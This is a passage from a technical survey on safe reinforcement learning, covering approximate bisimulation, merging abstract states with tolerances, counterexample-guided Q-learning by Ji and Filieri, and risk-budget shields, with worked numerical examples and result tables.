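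Random disturbances call for both tolerances. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, require paired states to have outputs at most r apart. For every action in the model, the real system must also have a response such that the two next states can be linked to form a pair again with probability at least 1 − ε. The response may depend on both current states, so it can include a correction like the one above. (Haesaert and colleagues write ε for the distance and δ for the probability.)

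For every policy in the model, the real system then has a policy whose risk over N steps is at most

(risk that the model leaves the shrunken safe region) + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ⁺¹

The first term accounts for the distance and the second for the probability. The exponent is N + 1 because the initial states may also fail to form a pair.

Suppose the robot that follows x′ = 0.5x + u also receives a random push at each step, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The model can use the transition probabilities at the centre of each box. If the robot and the model receive the same push, it doesn't affect the gap between their positions, which stays below 0.1 m as before. So r is 0.1 and ε is 0. One set of probabilities is therefore sound for every position in a box, as long as the safe region shrinks by 0.1 m on each side.

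A tolerance on probabilities alone would work badly in this corridor. The robot's expected next position from the centre of a box is 0.025 m from its expected next position from the edge. If the border between two boxes lies halfway between those positions, the chance of landing left of the border differs by 0.47 between the two starting points. If each box is its own group, ε would have to be at least 0.47.

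The model can also leave out the pushes altogether and become deterministic. Pushes up to a size c then count towards the distance, so r = (0.05 + c) / (1 − 0.5), and larger ones count towards ε:

| Largest push counted as distance | r | ε | Added risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| 0.06 m | 0.22 m | 0.0027 | 0.24 |
| 0.08 m | 0.26 m | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.0000006 | 0.00006 |

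With c = 0.08 m, a controller that keeps the model between −0.74 and 0.74 holds the robot's risk over 100 steps below 1%. The extra 6 cm of distance makes the bound useful because large pushes are very rare under a normal distribution. If extreme disturbances were frequent, the same extra distance would improve the bound less.

Haesaert and colleagues tested the relation on the heating of buildings. In one case they approximated a random model of two rooms by a deterministic one, with r = 0.16 degrees and ε = 0.073. In a simulation, the two models differed by more than r at 4 of 200 steps, while the theory allowed about 15. The formula above gives a bound of nearly 1 over 200 steps, so the result depends on restarting the model at the real temperatures after each separation.

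In the other case, an office's temperature had to stay within 0.5 degrees of its target for 30 minutes, or six steps. Haesaert and colleagues reduced a model with five state variables to one with two, then divided the smaller model's state space into a grid of 26 million points. They guaranteed a success probability of at least 68.4%, and in 100,000 simulated runs the temperature stayed within the limits 99.9% of the time.

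Half of this 32% comes from shrinking the permitted range from ±0.5 to about ±0.3 degrees, because the small model leaves the narrower range with a computed probability of 0.159. The allowance for grid error adds 0.098, and the tolerance ε adds 0.059. The bound is valid but would reject many safe controllers.

### What a learning agent would need to know

Building these models requires knowing the system's dynamics, or at least having a simulator with known error limits. The distance guarantee also requires a proven contraction factor below 1, or a feedback correction that produces one. If the system has random disturbances, the model builder must also know their distribution. An agent that starts without knowledge of its environment, like Ji and Filieri's, has none of these.

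Many standard environments would fail the stability condition even if their equations were known. A robot that moves by x′ = x + u has a factor of 1. A pole balanced upright on a cart tends to fall over, so small differences grow. A bouncing ball, as explained earlier, has no finite factor.

In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues train an agent as if it were acting in a finite grid model, without building the model or learning its transition probabilities. They bound the gap between the policy's probability of succeeding within a fixed number of steps in the continuous environment and the best possible probability. They tested the approach on room heating, road traffic and a car model with seven state variables.

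The guarantee does not require stability, but it requires a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the transition probabilities change as the state varies. Lavaei and colleagues derive this constant from a known noise distribution and limits on how the dynamics vary. The agent can learn without the equations, but someone has to know enough about them to supply the constant.

Estimating the factor L from data is unsafe. An engineer can start a simulator from pairs of nearby states, apply the same action and random disturbance to both, and record the ratio of the new distance between them to the old one. The largest observed ratio is only a lower bound on L. If all samples give 0.5 but the factor is 0.95 in a part of the corridor that no sample reached, the correct r is 1 m instead of 0.1 m. The measurement is harder on a physical robot, because nobody can repeat the same random disturbance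 from a second starting point.

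## Merging boxes into a smaller model

An agent that doesn't know its dynamics can still shrink its model by merging boxes with similar transition probabilities. When the probabilities are exact, the standard method is partition refinement, the repeated splitting described in the first section. In *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018) trace this method to Moore's algorithm for finite automata and credit Baier with the version for Markov chains.

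Take five boxes with one action each and no randomness. From a, the robot moves to z and stays there. From b it moves to c, and from c to u, the only unsafe box, where the run ends. Starting from the labels, partition refinement splits the five boxes as follows:

| Round | Groups | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {a, b, c, z}, {u} | Only u is unsafe |
| 1 | {a, b, z}, {c}, {u} | Only c leads to u |
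| 2 | {a, z}, {b}, {c}, {u} | Only b leads to c |
| 3 | no change | a and z both lead to {a, z} |

The quotient has four states and gives the correct risks of 0 for boxes a and z and 1 for boxes b and c. Each round takes one more step into account, so c, which is one step from danger, splits off in the first round, and b, which is two steps away, splits off in the second.

### Why a tolerance makes merging hard

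With estimated probabilities, exact refinement separates almost everything, so the algorithm needs a tolerance. But merging requires separate groups, and ε-bisimilarity doesn't provide them because it isn't transitive. Spork and colleagues study two stricter notions that do:

- A transitive ε-bisimulation is an ε-bisimulation that sorts the states into groups.
- An ε-perturbed bisimulation is a grouping that becomes an exact bisimulation after a small change to the model. The transition probabilities of each state may change by at most ε in total, counting increases and decreases.

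Under either notion, there may be no single best grouping, because a state may be able to join either of two others but not both. This can't happen with exact bisimulation, because if one valid grouping joins s with t and another joins t with u, all three can be grouped together.

Even a merge that introduces no error can prevent later ones, as an example adapted from Spork and colleagues shows. From box s, the robot moves to one of two identical boxes, each with a fall probability of 0.10. From box t, it moves to a box with a fall probability of 0.09 or to one with 0.11. All four moves have probability 0.5. With ε = 0.01, one of the identical boxes can merge with the 0.09 box and the other with the 0.11 box. Both s and t then lead to each merged box half the time, so they can merge too. Counting the goal and the pit, this reduces eight states to five. But if the program merges the two identical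 boxes first, the merged box can join only one of the other two. Then t leads to the remaining box half the time and s never does, so s and t can't merge and the model has six states.

Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states can be grouped is NP-complete under both notions, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Kiefer and Tang prove that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a small perturbation can reduce a Markov chain to k states, even if k is fixed at five. Their proof turns each instance of the subset-sum problem into a Markov chain. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target, for example whether some of 3, 5 and 7 add up to 8.

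In the chain for this example, state s leads to three equally dangerous boxes with probabilities 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15. State t leads to a slightly more dangerous box with probability 8/15 and a slightly less dangerous one with probability 7/15. The three boxes are exactly halfway between these two in danger, so each can join either one. But s and t can merge only if the boxes that join the more dangerous one have a total probability of 8/15. The program therefore has to find that 3 + 5 = 8. This is easy with three numbers, but each additional number doubles the number of possible choices.

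Even if a program doesn't seek the smallest model, merging one pair of similar states can distort the model badly. In the section on tolerances, the robot moved from s to u with probability 0.5 and from t to v with probability 0.48, and otherwise to the goal. The states s and t were 0.02-bisimilar, but only because u and v were also similar. If a program merges s and t but keeps u and v separate, the merged state leads to u with probability 0.25 and to v with probability 0.24. The transition probabilities of s then change by 0.5 in total. In an example by Kiefer and Tang, merging the wrong pair of ε-bisimilar states requires a change of at least 1/4 + ε, however small ε is.

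Merging all states connected by a chain of similar pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Kiefer and Tang construct Markov chains for which such merging requires a total change of at least (n + 1)ε for some state, where n can be as large as one likes if ε is small enough.

### Two fast algorithms

Kiefer and Tang give two algorithms that run in polynomial time and usually find a small model, though not always the smallest. Both follow the same outline:

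1. Merge all states that are exactly bisimilar.
2. Choose groups of similar states with the same label.
3. Merge each group and give the new state the average of its members' transition probabilities.
4. Merge any states that have become exactly bisimilar, and return to step 2 until nothing more merges.

The algorithms differ in how they choose the groups. In each pass, one algorithm merges the closest pair of states if their distance is at most a tolerance ε₂. To measure the distance between s and t, it temporarily treats them as a single state that the robot never leaves, and finds which other states are then exactly bisimilar. The distance is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of moving from s and from t into each of the resulting groups. Kiefer and Tang call this the local bisimilarity distance.

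In the example with s, t, u and v, the robot falls from u with probability 0.10 and from v with probability 0.12. The local distance between u and v is 0.02, while the distance between s and t is 0.5. With ε₂ = 0.02, the algorithm first merges u and v into a state with a fall probability of 0.11. This reduces the distance between s and t to 0.02, so the algorithm merges them next. The resulting state leads to the merged u and v with probability 0.49, so its risk is 0.49 · 0.11 = 0.0539. The original risks were 0.05 for s and 0.0576 for t.

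Merging pairs one at a time fails when two pairs depend on each other. Suppose one robot shuttles between s₁ and s₂ and another shuttles between t₁ and t₂, with almost the same probabilities. The local distance between s₁ and t₁ stays large until s₂ and t₂ have merged, and vice versa. In Kiefer and Tang's example, both local distances are 1/2, so the algorithm merges neither pair.

The other algorithm, approximate partition refinement, avoids this deadlock by starting with large groups and splitting them. It first groups the states by label, then goes through the states of each group one by one. A state may join a subgroup if its probabilities of moving into the current groups differ from those of every member by at most ε₂ in total. If several subgroups qualify, the state joins the one with the smallest average difference. If none does, it starts a new subgroup. The algorithm repeats this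 with the new groups until no group splits. The two shuttling robots start in the same groups and stay together in every round. This algorithm doesn't halve the sum of the differences, so merging s with t and u with v requires ε₂ = 0.04 instead of 0.02, but it merges both pairs in a single pass.

The result can depend on the order of the states. In the row of boxes c₀ to c₁₀ from the section on tolerances, the robot falls from cᵢ with probability i/10, so neighbouring boxes differ by 0.2 in total. Suppose ε₂ is 0.2 and the goal has its own label. Going through the row from left to right produces six groups: five pairs and a single box. If the program starts with boxes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, boxes 0, 3 and 6 have no subgroup to join, and the result is seven groups. The effect is larger in an example by Kiefer and Tang, where three states with the same label all merge in one order and stay separate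 in another.

### Recovering a model from noisy probabilities

Each pass of either algorithm changes each state's transition probabilities by at most ε₂ in total. After i passes, the small model is therefore the exact quotient of a chain that differs from the input by at most iε₂ per state. If the input differs from the true chain by at most ε per state, then the quotiented chain differs from the true chain by at most ε + iε₂ per state.

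Kiefer and Tang tested the algorithms on standard models of protocols and randomised algorithms with fewer than 100,000 states. They perturbed the transition probabilities and checked whether merging recovered the structure of the original quotient. For models with fewer than 300 states, they estimated the probabilities from samples. Larger models would have required too many samples, so they added artificial noise. The table shows the number of states in four of the larger models after approximate partition refinement. The noise was 0.0001 in the first row and 0.001 in the others:

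| Model | Original | Exact quotient, no noise | Exact quotient, with noise | ε₂ = 0.001 | ε₂ = 0.01 | ε₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilisation, 15 processes | 32,768 | 612 | 32,739 | 3,489 | 612 | 25,893 |
| Bounded retransmission protocol | 4,359 | 2,185 | 3,453 | 2,350 | 2,185 | 388 |
| Crowds anonymity protocol | 18,817 | 50 | 9,237 | 5,249 | 50 | 50 |
| Contract signing | 74,750 | 992 | 1,071 | 992 | 992 | 992 |

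Noise can make exact merging ineffective, as the first row shows, but a suitable tolerance can fix this. With ε₂ = 0.01, all four models shrink to the size of their noise-free exact quotients. A tolerance that is too large can merge states that should stay separate, as in the retransmission protocol, where 2,185 states shrink to 388. It can also leave the model too big. In the first row, ε₂ = 0.1 leaves 25,893 states, probably because early rounds group the wrong states together and later rounds split those groups again.

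Choosing ε₂ requires some idea of how large the noise is, and sometimes no tested value works. For example, the true quotient of a smaller version of the retransmission protocol has 440 states. With noise of 0.01, ε₂ = 0.01 left 472 states and ε₂ = 0.1 left 100. The pairwise algorithm did worse overall. On a self-stabilisation model with 32 states, it stopped at 22 states, while refinement found the correct 4. It also did not finish on the large models within two hours.

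The guarantee can be weak even when merging recovers the right structure. For the retransmission protocol in the table, noise of 0.001 and one pass with ε₂ = 0.01 add up to a difference of 0.011, so the small model is 0.0055-bisimilar to the true one. Over 100 steps, the general bound allows their risks to differ by up to 0.42. The actual difference may be far smaller, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

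The averages in step 3 also make the small model unsound, since the merged state's risk of 0.0539 understates the risk of t. Keeping the range of each probability instead of its average can fix this, and it turns the small model into an interval MDP. The merged u and v would have a fall probability between 0.10 and 0.12, and the merged s and t would lead there with a probability between 0.48 and 0.50. The worst case is 0.50 · 0.12 = 0.06, which is a valid upper bound for both s and t if the original probabilities are correct.

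Kiefer and Tang give algorithms for Markov chains and leave the extension to MDPs as an open question. The algorithms apply unchanged when the agent's policy is fixed.

### Searching for the closest small model

A more ambitious approach fixes the number of states k and looks for the best chain of that size. Bacci and colleagues measure closeness with a bisimilarity distance. The distance between two states is the probability that robots starting in them ever have different labels, when their random moves are linked to make that probability as small as possible. Because this distance covers the whole future, it bounds the difference in risk even without a step limit.

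The best smaller chain doesn't have to come from merging states. Bacci and colleagues give an example in which a chain must be reduced to five states, and only two of its states are at a distance below 1 from each other. Merging these two gives a chain at distance at least 1/4 from the original, whatever probabilities the merged state gets, but a different five-state chain is at distance 1/6. However, if the states of such a chain aren't groups of boxes, a learning agent can't look up which abstract state it is in.

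The search also takes a lot of computation. Bacci and colleagues prove that a closest chain always exists, but that deciding whether some chain with k states lies within a given distance is NP-hard. They write the search as an optimisation problem with products of unknowns, but the solvers they tried failed on chains with more than five states. They therefore propose a heuristic that improves a candidate chain step by step but may miss the best one.

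The distance is poorly suited to sampled data because, as Kiefer and Tang point out, a tiny change in a transition probability can raise the distance between two states from 0 to 1. The robots on firm and loose ground are an example, since the one on loose ground eventually falls, however small its chance of falling at each step.

### Merging adjacent boxes

Ji and Filieri use a much simpler rule to keep their abstract models small. Two boxes s and s′ are adjacent if they share at least one dividing boundary. They may merge if they are adjacent, have the same label and satisfy, for every action a,

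|P(s, a, safe) − P(s′, a, safe)| ≤ ε

|P(s, a, unsafe) − P(s′, a, unsafe)| ≤ ε

Here "safe" stands for all safe boxes together and "unsafe" for all unsafe ones. The probabilities of moving to "safe" and to "unsafe" add up to 1, so it is enough to compare, for each action, the probability of entering an unsafe box in the next step.

The merging proceeds in levels. Level 0 contains the original boxes, and merging similar neighbours produces level 1. The program then compares and merges the level 1 states in the same way, and repeats this until no more merges are possible. The procedure takes little computation, and every merged state is a connected region of the original space.

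Ji and Filieri describe the rule as an adaptation of approximate simulation, but it is much weaker than ε-bisimulation. It compares the probabilities of moving into the two label groups and never splits those groups further, which amounts to stopping partition refinement after the first round.

Ji and Filieri's rule, as written, can merge boxes with different risks, though they don't discuss this case. In the five-box example from the start of this section, suppose a and b are adjacent and z lies elsewhere. Both a and b are safe, and neither leads to danger in the next step, so they merge even at ε = 0. If the agent has visited them equally often, the merged state leads to z and c half the time each. Its risk is 1/2, while the true risk is 0 from a and 1 from b.

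No tolerance below 1 would make a and b ε-bisimilar, because a leads to a box where the robot is safe forever and b leads to one where it is about to fail. The risk bounds for ε-bisimulation therefore don't apply to models merged in this way. More data wouldn't help, since the probabilities in the example are already exact.

The size of the error depends on how often the agent has visited a and b. If it has made nine times as many visits to a as to b, the merged state has a risk of 0.1. That is below the limit λ = 0.2 that Ji and Filieri use in three of their environments, although every run through b ends in failure.

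Merging can also overstate risk. Suppose z is adjacent to a as well. All three boxes then merge, because z doesn't lead to danger in the next step either. If the robot visits the three boxes equally often, the merged state leads back to itself with probability 2/3 and to c with probability 1/3. In this model the robot eventually moves to c, so all three boxes get a risk of 1, even though two of them are perfectly safe.

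Such boxes are common in systems with momentum. A car may be two steps from hitting a wall and already unable to stop in time, while a car slightly further back can still brake. If neither car can hit the wall in the next step, the rule merges their boxes, even though the border between them is the most important one in the model. In Ji and Filieri's environments, the agent picks a new direction at every step and carries no speed over from the last one. It can usually still turn away when danger is two steps ahead, so the rule probably does less harm there.

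Ji and Filieri claim that their merging keeps finer detail near danger and merges more aggressively in safe regions. They argue that boxes close to an unsafe region tend to differ in where the next step leads, so they are less likely to be merged. They also expect the model to be coarser where it takes more steps to determine how a run ends. This fits the example, in which c stays separate and b does not. But the detail extends only as far as the agent can move in one step. If each move covers only one box, the detailed zone is one box wide, but it may span many small boxes in their Mars rover environment, where a single move can cover up to about 10 units.

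Repeated merging adds another error, because each level compares averages. Suppose the chance of entering danger in the next step is 0.100, 0.109, 0.118 and 0.127 in four neighbouring boxes, and ε is 0.01. The first two boxes can merge, and so can the last two. If the agent has visited the two middle boxes far more often than the outer ones, the merged boxes have averages close to 0.109 and 0.118, which differ by less than ε. All four boxes then merge, although the outer two differ by 0.027. Each level can move the average up to ε further from a member's own value.

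A natural fix is to continue the refinement after the first round, comparing the probabilities of moving into each current group instead of only into the safe and unsafe ones. In the example with five boxes, the second round separates b from a. This is approximate partition refinement that compares only adjacent boxes, with a separate comparison for each action. The resulting model would usually have more states, which matters to Ji and Filieri because the computation needed for the optimisation they run on the model depends on its size.

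### Compressing a finished shield

Boxes can also merge after the safety calculation. *Uppaal Coshy*, the tool that reduced the bouncing ball's 1.43 million boxes to 2,972 rectangles, first computes the safe actions for every box of the full grid. Brorholt and colleagues call two boxes similar if the shield allows the same actions in both. If each of the five boxes has one action, the shield allows it in a and z but not in b or c. Boxes a and b therefore stay separate, even if they are adjacent and neither leads to danger in the next step.

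The compression algorithm, called Caap, starts with every box as its own region and tries to extend one region at a time into a larger rectangle. An extension has to satisfy three rules:

- The shield allows the same actions everywhere in the larger rectangle.
- The rectangle doesn't overlap a region that the algorithm has already fixed.
- The extension doesn't cut another region into two new ones.

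The tool stores the result as a decision tree. Each inner node compares one coordinate with a number, such as whether the ball's velocity is below −3 m/s, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. The agent finds its allowed actions by following the comparisons from the root to a leaf. Because the tree allows the same actions as the grid, the compression needs no tolerance and adds no error, though any error in the original shield remains. The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest possible tree, which other methods can find by enumeration.

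Merging boxes that have the same allowed actions saves memory, but the tool still has to solve the full grid first. The merged regions also can't replace the boxes in a new risk calculation, because two boxes with the same allowed actions may lead to different places with different probabilities. Anyone who changes the safety requirement therefore has to go back to the original grid.

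## Checking and training for safety on the small model

A small model can help keep an agent safe in two ways. The agent can practise on the most dangerous part of the model until it stops choosing the actions that lead to danger there. This makes accidents rarer but does not block any actions. Alternatively, a shield can use the model to block actions that would push the risk above the limit λ, which is supposed to guarantee that limit from the first step.

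### When the agent stops exploring

Ji and Filieri chose practice. Their agent explores the real environment with Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This value estimates the future reward after taking a in s. When the agent moves to s′ and receives the reward r, it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over all actions a′, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how fast the agent learns. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. In continuous environments, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the values.

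After each run, a Bayesian test updates the likely range of the agent's accident probability. The agent stops exploring when the odds that this probability exceeds λ rise above a threshold, the Bayes factor. Ji and Filieri set this threshold to 1 and require at least 50 samples before the test can stop the agent.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and every accident probability is equally plausible at the start. After 50 runs with nine falls, the chance that the true probability exceeds 0.2 is 42%, so the agent continues. With ten falls, the chance is 56%, so it stops. With a Bayes factor of 10, it would stop only at 14 falls. A low factor lets the agent react quickly but causes false alarms, since an agent with an acceptable accident probability of 0.15 has a 21% chance of ten or more falls in 50 runs. On the frozen lake, the share of runs without an accident was about 42% with a factor of 1 and 37% to 40%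 with a factor of 10. Ji and Filieri warn that a very small factor can make the agent so cautious that it never reaches its goal.

### Finding the dangerous part of the model

When exploration stops, the program updates the boxes and their transition frequencies. An optimiser then looks for a counterexample, which is a smallest part of the model where the risk from the initial state exceeds λ. For each transition ℓ, the variable x(ℓ) is 1 if the counterexample includes the transition and 0 otherwise, and p(s) is the risk from s within the counterexample. The optimiser minimises

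Σ ω(ℓ) · x(ℓ) − ½ · ω₀ · p(s₀)

where s₀ is the initial state, ω(ℓ) is the cost of including a transition, and ω₀ is a weight that favours counterexamples with a higher risk. The solution has to meet these conditions:

- p(s₀) is above λ, and p(s) is 1 in every unsafe state.
- Each state has at most one chosen action, and p(s) is 0 in a safe state without one.
- A transition from s to s′ contributes at most P(s, a, s′) · p(s′) to the risk, or nothing if the counterexample leaves it out.
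- p(s) is at most the sum of these contributions for the chosen action.

Further conditions exclude loops that never reach danger.

For the robot at the ledge with λ = 0.05, a counterexample needs only two transitions if all transitions count equally. The robot drives fast from the start to the edge with probability 0.4, then falls with probability 0.2, which gives a risk of 0.08. With λ = 0.09, the counterexample also needs the transition from the edge back to the start, because only repeated attempts raise the risk to 0.1. Driving slowly doesn't appear in a counterexample at either limit, since its risk is only 0.021.

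In most environments some policy leads straight to danger, so the maximum risk exceeds λ and a counterexample exists even if the agent would never behave that way. Ji and Filieri therefore penalise transitions less when the agent gives their actions a high Q-value, which directs the optimiser towards mistakes the agent is likely to make.

To find more counterexamples, the program forbids some of the choices in those it has already found and solves the problem again. On a laptop, the average solving time per counterexample was 0.08 seconds in the discrete grid, 0.71 on the frozen lake, 2.31 in the hybrid grid (a continuous version of the discrete one) and 3.87 in the Mars rover environment, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. An offline phase used an average of 6, 11, 19 and 21 counterexamples, respectively, so solving took between about half a second and 80 seconds per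 phase.

### Replaying recorded transitions

The agent then practises inside each counterexample:

1. It starts in the initial state and takes the action that the counterexample prescribes for the current box.
2. The program draws the next box using the counterexample's transition probabilities.
3. From the agent's past runs, the program picks a recorded transition between these two boxes under the same action, and the agent updates its Q-values with it.
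4. If the transition ends in an unsafe box, the agent receives a penalty and the simulated run ends. Otherwise the agent continues from the new box.

If no recorded transition fits, the program discards the simulated run. This can happen when the model labels a safe region as unsafe.

Suppose the robot values driving fast at 0.90, driving slowly at 0.85 and recovering from the edge at 0.50. Let the learning rate α be 0.1, the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the penalty for falling be −1. The robot replays the counterexample, which has two transitions. The step to the edge lowers the value of driving fast to 0.855, and the fall lowers the value of recovering to 0.35. A second replay lowers the value of driving fast to 0.801, so the robot now prefers to drive slowly. The penalty affects this first decision because each update includes the discounted value of the next state.

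Each update uses a transition that the agent experienced. The model only determines which transitions are replayed and how often, so an error in the model cannot introduce a fall that never happened, but it can still distort the Q-values. Every replay in the example ends in the pit, while a real robot falls from the edge only one time in five. Enough replays would push the value of driving fast towards −0.9, far below its true value. Real exploration would correct this only slowly, because the robot now rarely drives fast.

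The size of the penalty mattered little in tests on the frozen lake. Ji and Filieri varied it from −0.1 to −1, with 20 to 100 simulated runs per counterexample, and the safety rate stayed between 40% and 46%.

Ji and Filieri also prove that the agent eventually learns a policy that both earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety requirement, if such a policy exists. The proof relies on the convergence of Q-learning, which requires finitely many states and enough visits to each state and action, so it doesn't directly cover a DQN. Assuming that such a policy exists is also a strong condition. If driving fast across the room earns the most reward, the highest-reward policy breaks the limit. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the Q-values may then oscillate and that the agent can end up with the unsafe policy. Offline practice would make it drive fast less often in the meantime.

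### Results in four environments

Ji and Filieri compared guided agents with plain Q-learning in two discrete environments and with a plain DQN in two continuous ones. In the grids, the agent has to visit two goals in order, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction. On the frozen lake, it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The results are averages over ten training runs:

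| Environment | Concrete states | Abstract states | Required safety rate (1 − λ) | Safety rate, plain | Safety rate, guided | Reward, plain | Reward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid grid | infinite | 41 | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | infinite | 149 | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

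The safety rate rose in every environment, with relative gains of 91%, 31%, 25% and 14%. Ji and Filieri report the mean of these gains, 40.3%, as their main result. They correctly describe it as an increase in the safety rate in their introduction, but in their abstract they call it a reduction in safety violations. Accidents in the discrete grid fell from 701 to 428 per 1,000 runs, a reduction of 39%. The reductions in the other environments were 16%, 31% and 29%, and the mean over all four was 29%.

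None of the guided agents in the table reached the required safety rate. The figures appear to cover all of training, including the early accidents that taught the agent where the danger was, so an agent can miss the required rate on average and still meet it later. In the discrete grid, the safety rate did pass the required rate, and the agent needed no more offline phases after the first 1,000 runs. But if the required rate must hold during learning, the method failed in all four environments.

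The extra safety reduced reward by 9% in the Mars rover environment. Ji and Filieri suggest that a more careful agent explores less boldly and so takes longer to find the best policy. In the other three environments, reward rose slightly.

They also tested LCRL, an earlier method that changes the reward during training to discourage violations. It applied only to the two discrete environments, where it reached safety rates of 0.387 and 0.401, below those of the guided agents.

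The experiments don't isolate the contribution of the small model, because a guided agent also gets extra training and explicit penalties for danger that the plain agents don't. A useful comparison would be an agent that replays its recorded accidents with the same penalty, without boxes or an optimiser. If it did as well as the guided agent, the abstraction would be unnecessary for this purpose.

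The method seems to have no published replication or direct extension. Related work uses counterexamples in other ways. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* treats the verification tool as an expert that corrects the agent's policy whenever the policy fails. In tests that included the frozen lake and the puzzle game Sokoban, this reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70%. *Trainify* uses counterexamples to improve the abstraction. It trains an agent on coarse abstract states, splits them where verification fails, and trains again until the agent meets all the requirements. Its tests covered six classic control systems.

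*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) uses no abstraction. It repairs the policy together with a safety critic, a learned estimate of how safe the agent's behaviour is, which replaces computationally demanding simulations. The paper predicts less cautious agents because there is no abstraction error, but it leaves the experiments to future work.

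### A shield with a risk budget

The shields described in the section on boxes forbid every action that could ever lead to danger. A requirement that allows some risk needs a different rule, because many small risks can add up to more than the limit λ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a risk budget, which starts at λ and changes as the agent moves.

The program first uses value iteration to compute β(s), an upper limit on the risk from state s under the safest policy. For the robot at the ledge, the safest policy is to drive slowly, which gives a β of 0.021 at the start and 0.211 at the edge. β is 0 at the goal and 1 in the pit.

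When the agent picks an action a in a state s with budget y, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The shield allows this choice if

- v(s′) is at least β(s′) for every next state s′;
- Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) is at most y.

If the agent picks its action at random, the average of these sums over its actions must be at most y. If the transition probabilities are known only within limits, each sum uses the worst-case probabilities within those limits.

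Suppose λ is 0.05. Driving fast leads to the edge with probability 0.4, so it needs a budget of at least 0.4 · 0.211 = 0.084, and the shield blocks it. The robot may still choose at random between driving fast and driving slowly, as long as it drives fast with probability at most 0.46. Choosing fast with probability 0.46 would use up the whole budget, so the robot would have to drive slowly if it later returned to the start.

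The robot can also save its budget for later. If it drives slowly, it reaches the edge with probability only 0.1, so it can assign the edge a budget of 0.5. If it then gets back to the start, it will have enough budget left to drive fast. This plan has a risk of 0.025, well within the limit, but a shield that always blocked driving fast at the start would forbid it.

Searching through all possible budgets takes a lot of computation, so the implementation adds the same amount to β in every next state. This is simple but wastes budget on states where it isn't needed, such as the goal. After driving slowly, the robot gets a budget of 0.239 at the edge instead of 0.5. If it returns to the start, it has a budget of 0.057, which is still not enough to drive fast every time.

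Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the coins out of their abstraction of the Pacman game, which makes the shield's model much smaller. The 28 free cells allow up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost, but without the coins the model has only 4,624 states.

The method also handles requirements about the order of events. In one grid, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. The program tracks this with an automaton of 22 states. Combining the automaton with the grid's 225 cells gives a model with 4,950 states, in which breaking the rule counts as reaching an unsafe state.

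### Why the budget limits the risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the safety requirement. The proof rests on three facts:

- The expected budget after a step is never higher than the budget before it, because the shield checks this for every choice.
- The budget is 1 whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state, because β is 1 there.
- The budget is never negative.

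If the process stops when the agent reaches danger, or after k steps if it hasn't, the expected budget at that moment is at most λ. The budget is 1 if the agent has reached danger and at least 0 otherwise, so the expected budget is at least the probability that the agent has reached danger. The risk within k steps is therefore at most λ. This holds for every k, so it also holds without a step limit.

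They also prove that the agent never gets stuck. Its budget is always at least β(s), so it can always afford the safest action.

If the probabilities come from data, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as their estimated limits.

### What a tolerance would add to the risk

As noted earlier, the proof also requires the grouping to be an exact bisimulation, so it doesn't cover boxes merged with a tolerance ε.

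We can see what a tolerance would change by going through the proof again. Suppose that from every concrete state in a group, the probability of moving into any set of groups differs from the model's by at most ε. All budgets lie between 0 and 1, so the real expected budget after a step can exceed the model's by at most ε. The budget may then rise by ε per step on average, and the risk over k steps is at most

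λ + kε

With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this allows a risk of 0.15 over ten steps, three times the intended limit. Over 100 steps the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. With ε = 0.0001, the bound over 100 steps falls to 0.06.

Without a step limit, the extra risk is again at most ε times the largest expected number of steps until the outcome is decided. For the robot at the ledge, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore raises the guaranteed limit from 0.05 to 0.0675. An engineer could compensate by building the shield for a limit of 0.0325, which still allows driving slowly, with its risk of 0.021. If the reduced limit fell below the risk of the safest policy, no shield could meet it.

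Another remedy is to widen the limits on the transition probabilities. When the probabilities are known only within limits, an exact grouping requires all the states in a box to have the same set of possible probabilities. The model can meet this condition by giving them all one set that covers the probabilities at every position in the box. The real environment is then one of the cases that the shield guards against, so the soundness theorem applies without an extra term. Known dynamics or a valid Lipschitz constant can provide such sets, as explained earlier.

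Neither remedy helps if the model labels a box safe when it contains an undiscovered pit. A shield built on Ji and Filieri's model would therefore not prevent the agent's first accident.

### How much reward a shield gives up

A good shield should also leave the agent enough freedom to earn reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for every safe policy, the shield allows another whose total reward is lower by at most 2B · e. Here B is the largest possible size of the total reward, and

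e = δ / (δ + λ − β(s₀))

where δ is the largest error in β. If the program computes β exactly, the shield costs nothing compared with the best safe policy. With λ = 0.05, β(s₀) = 0.022 and δ = 0.001, e is about 0.034, so the loss is at most 7% of B.

If the model comes from data, e grows by

ηH / (κ + ηH)

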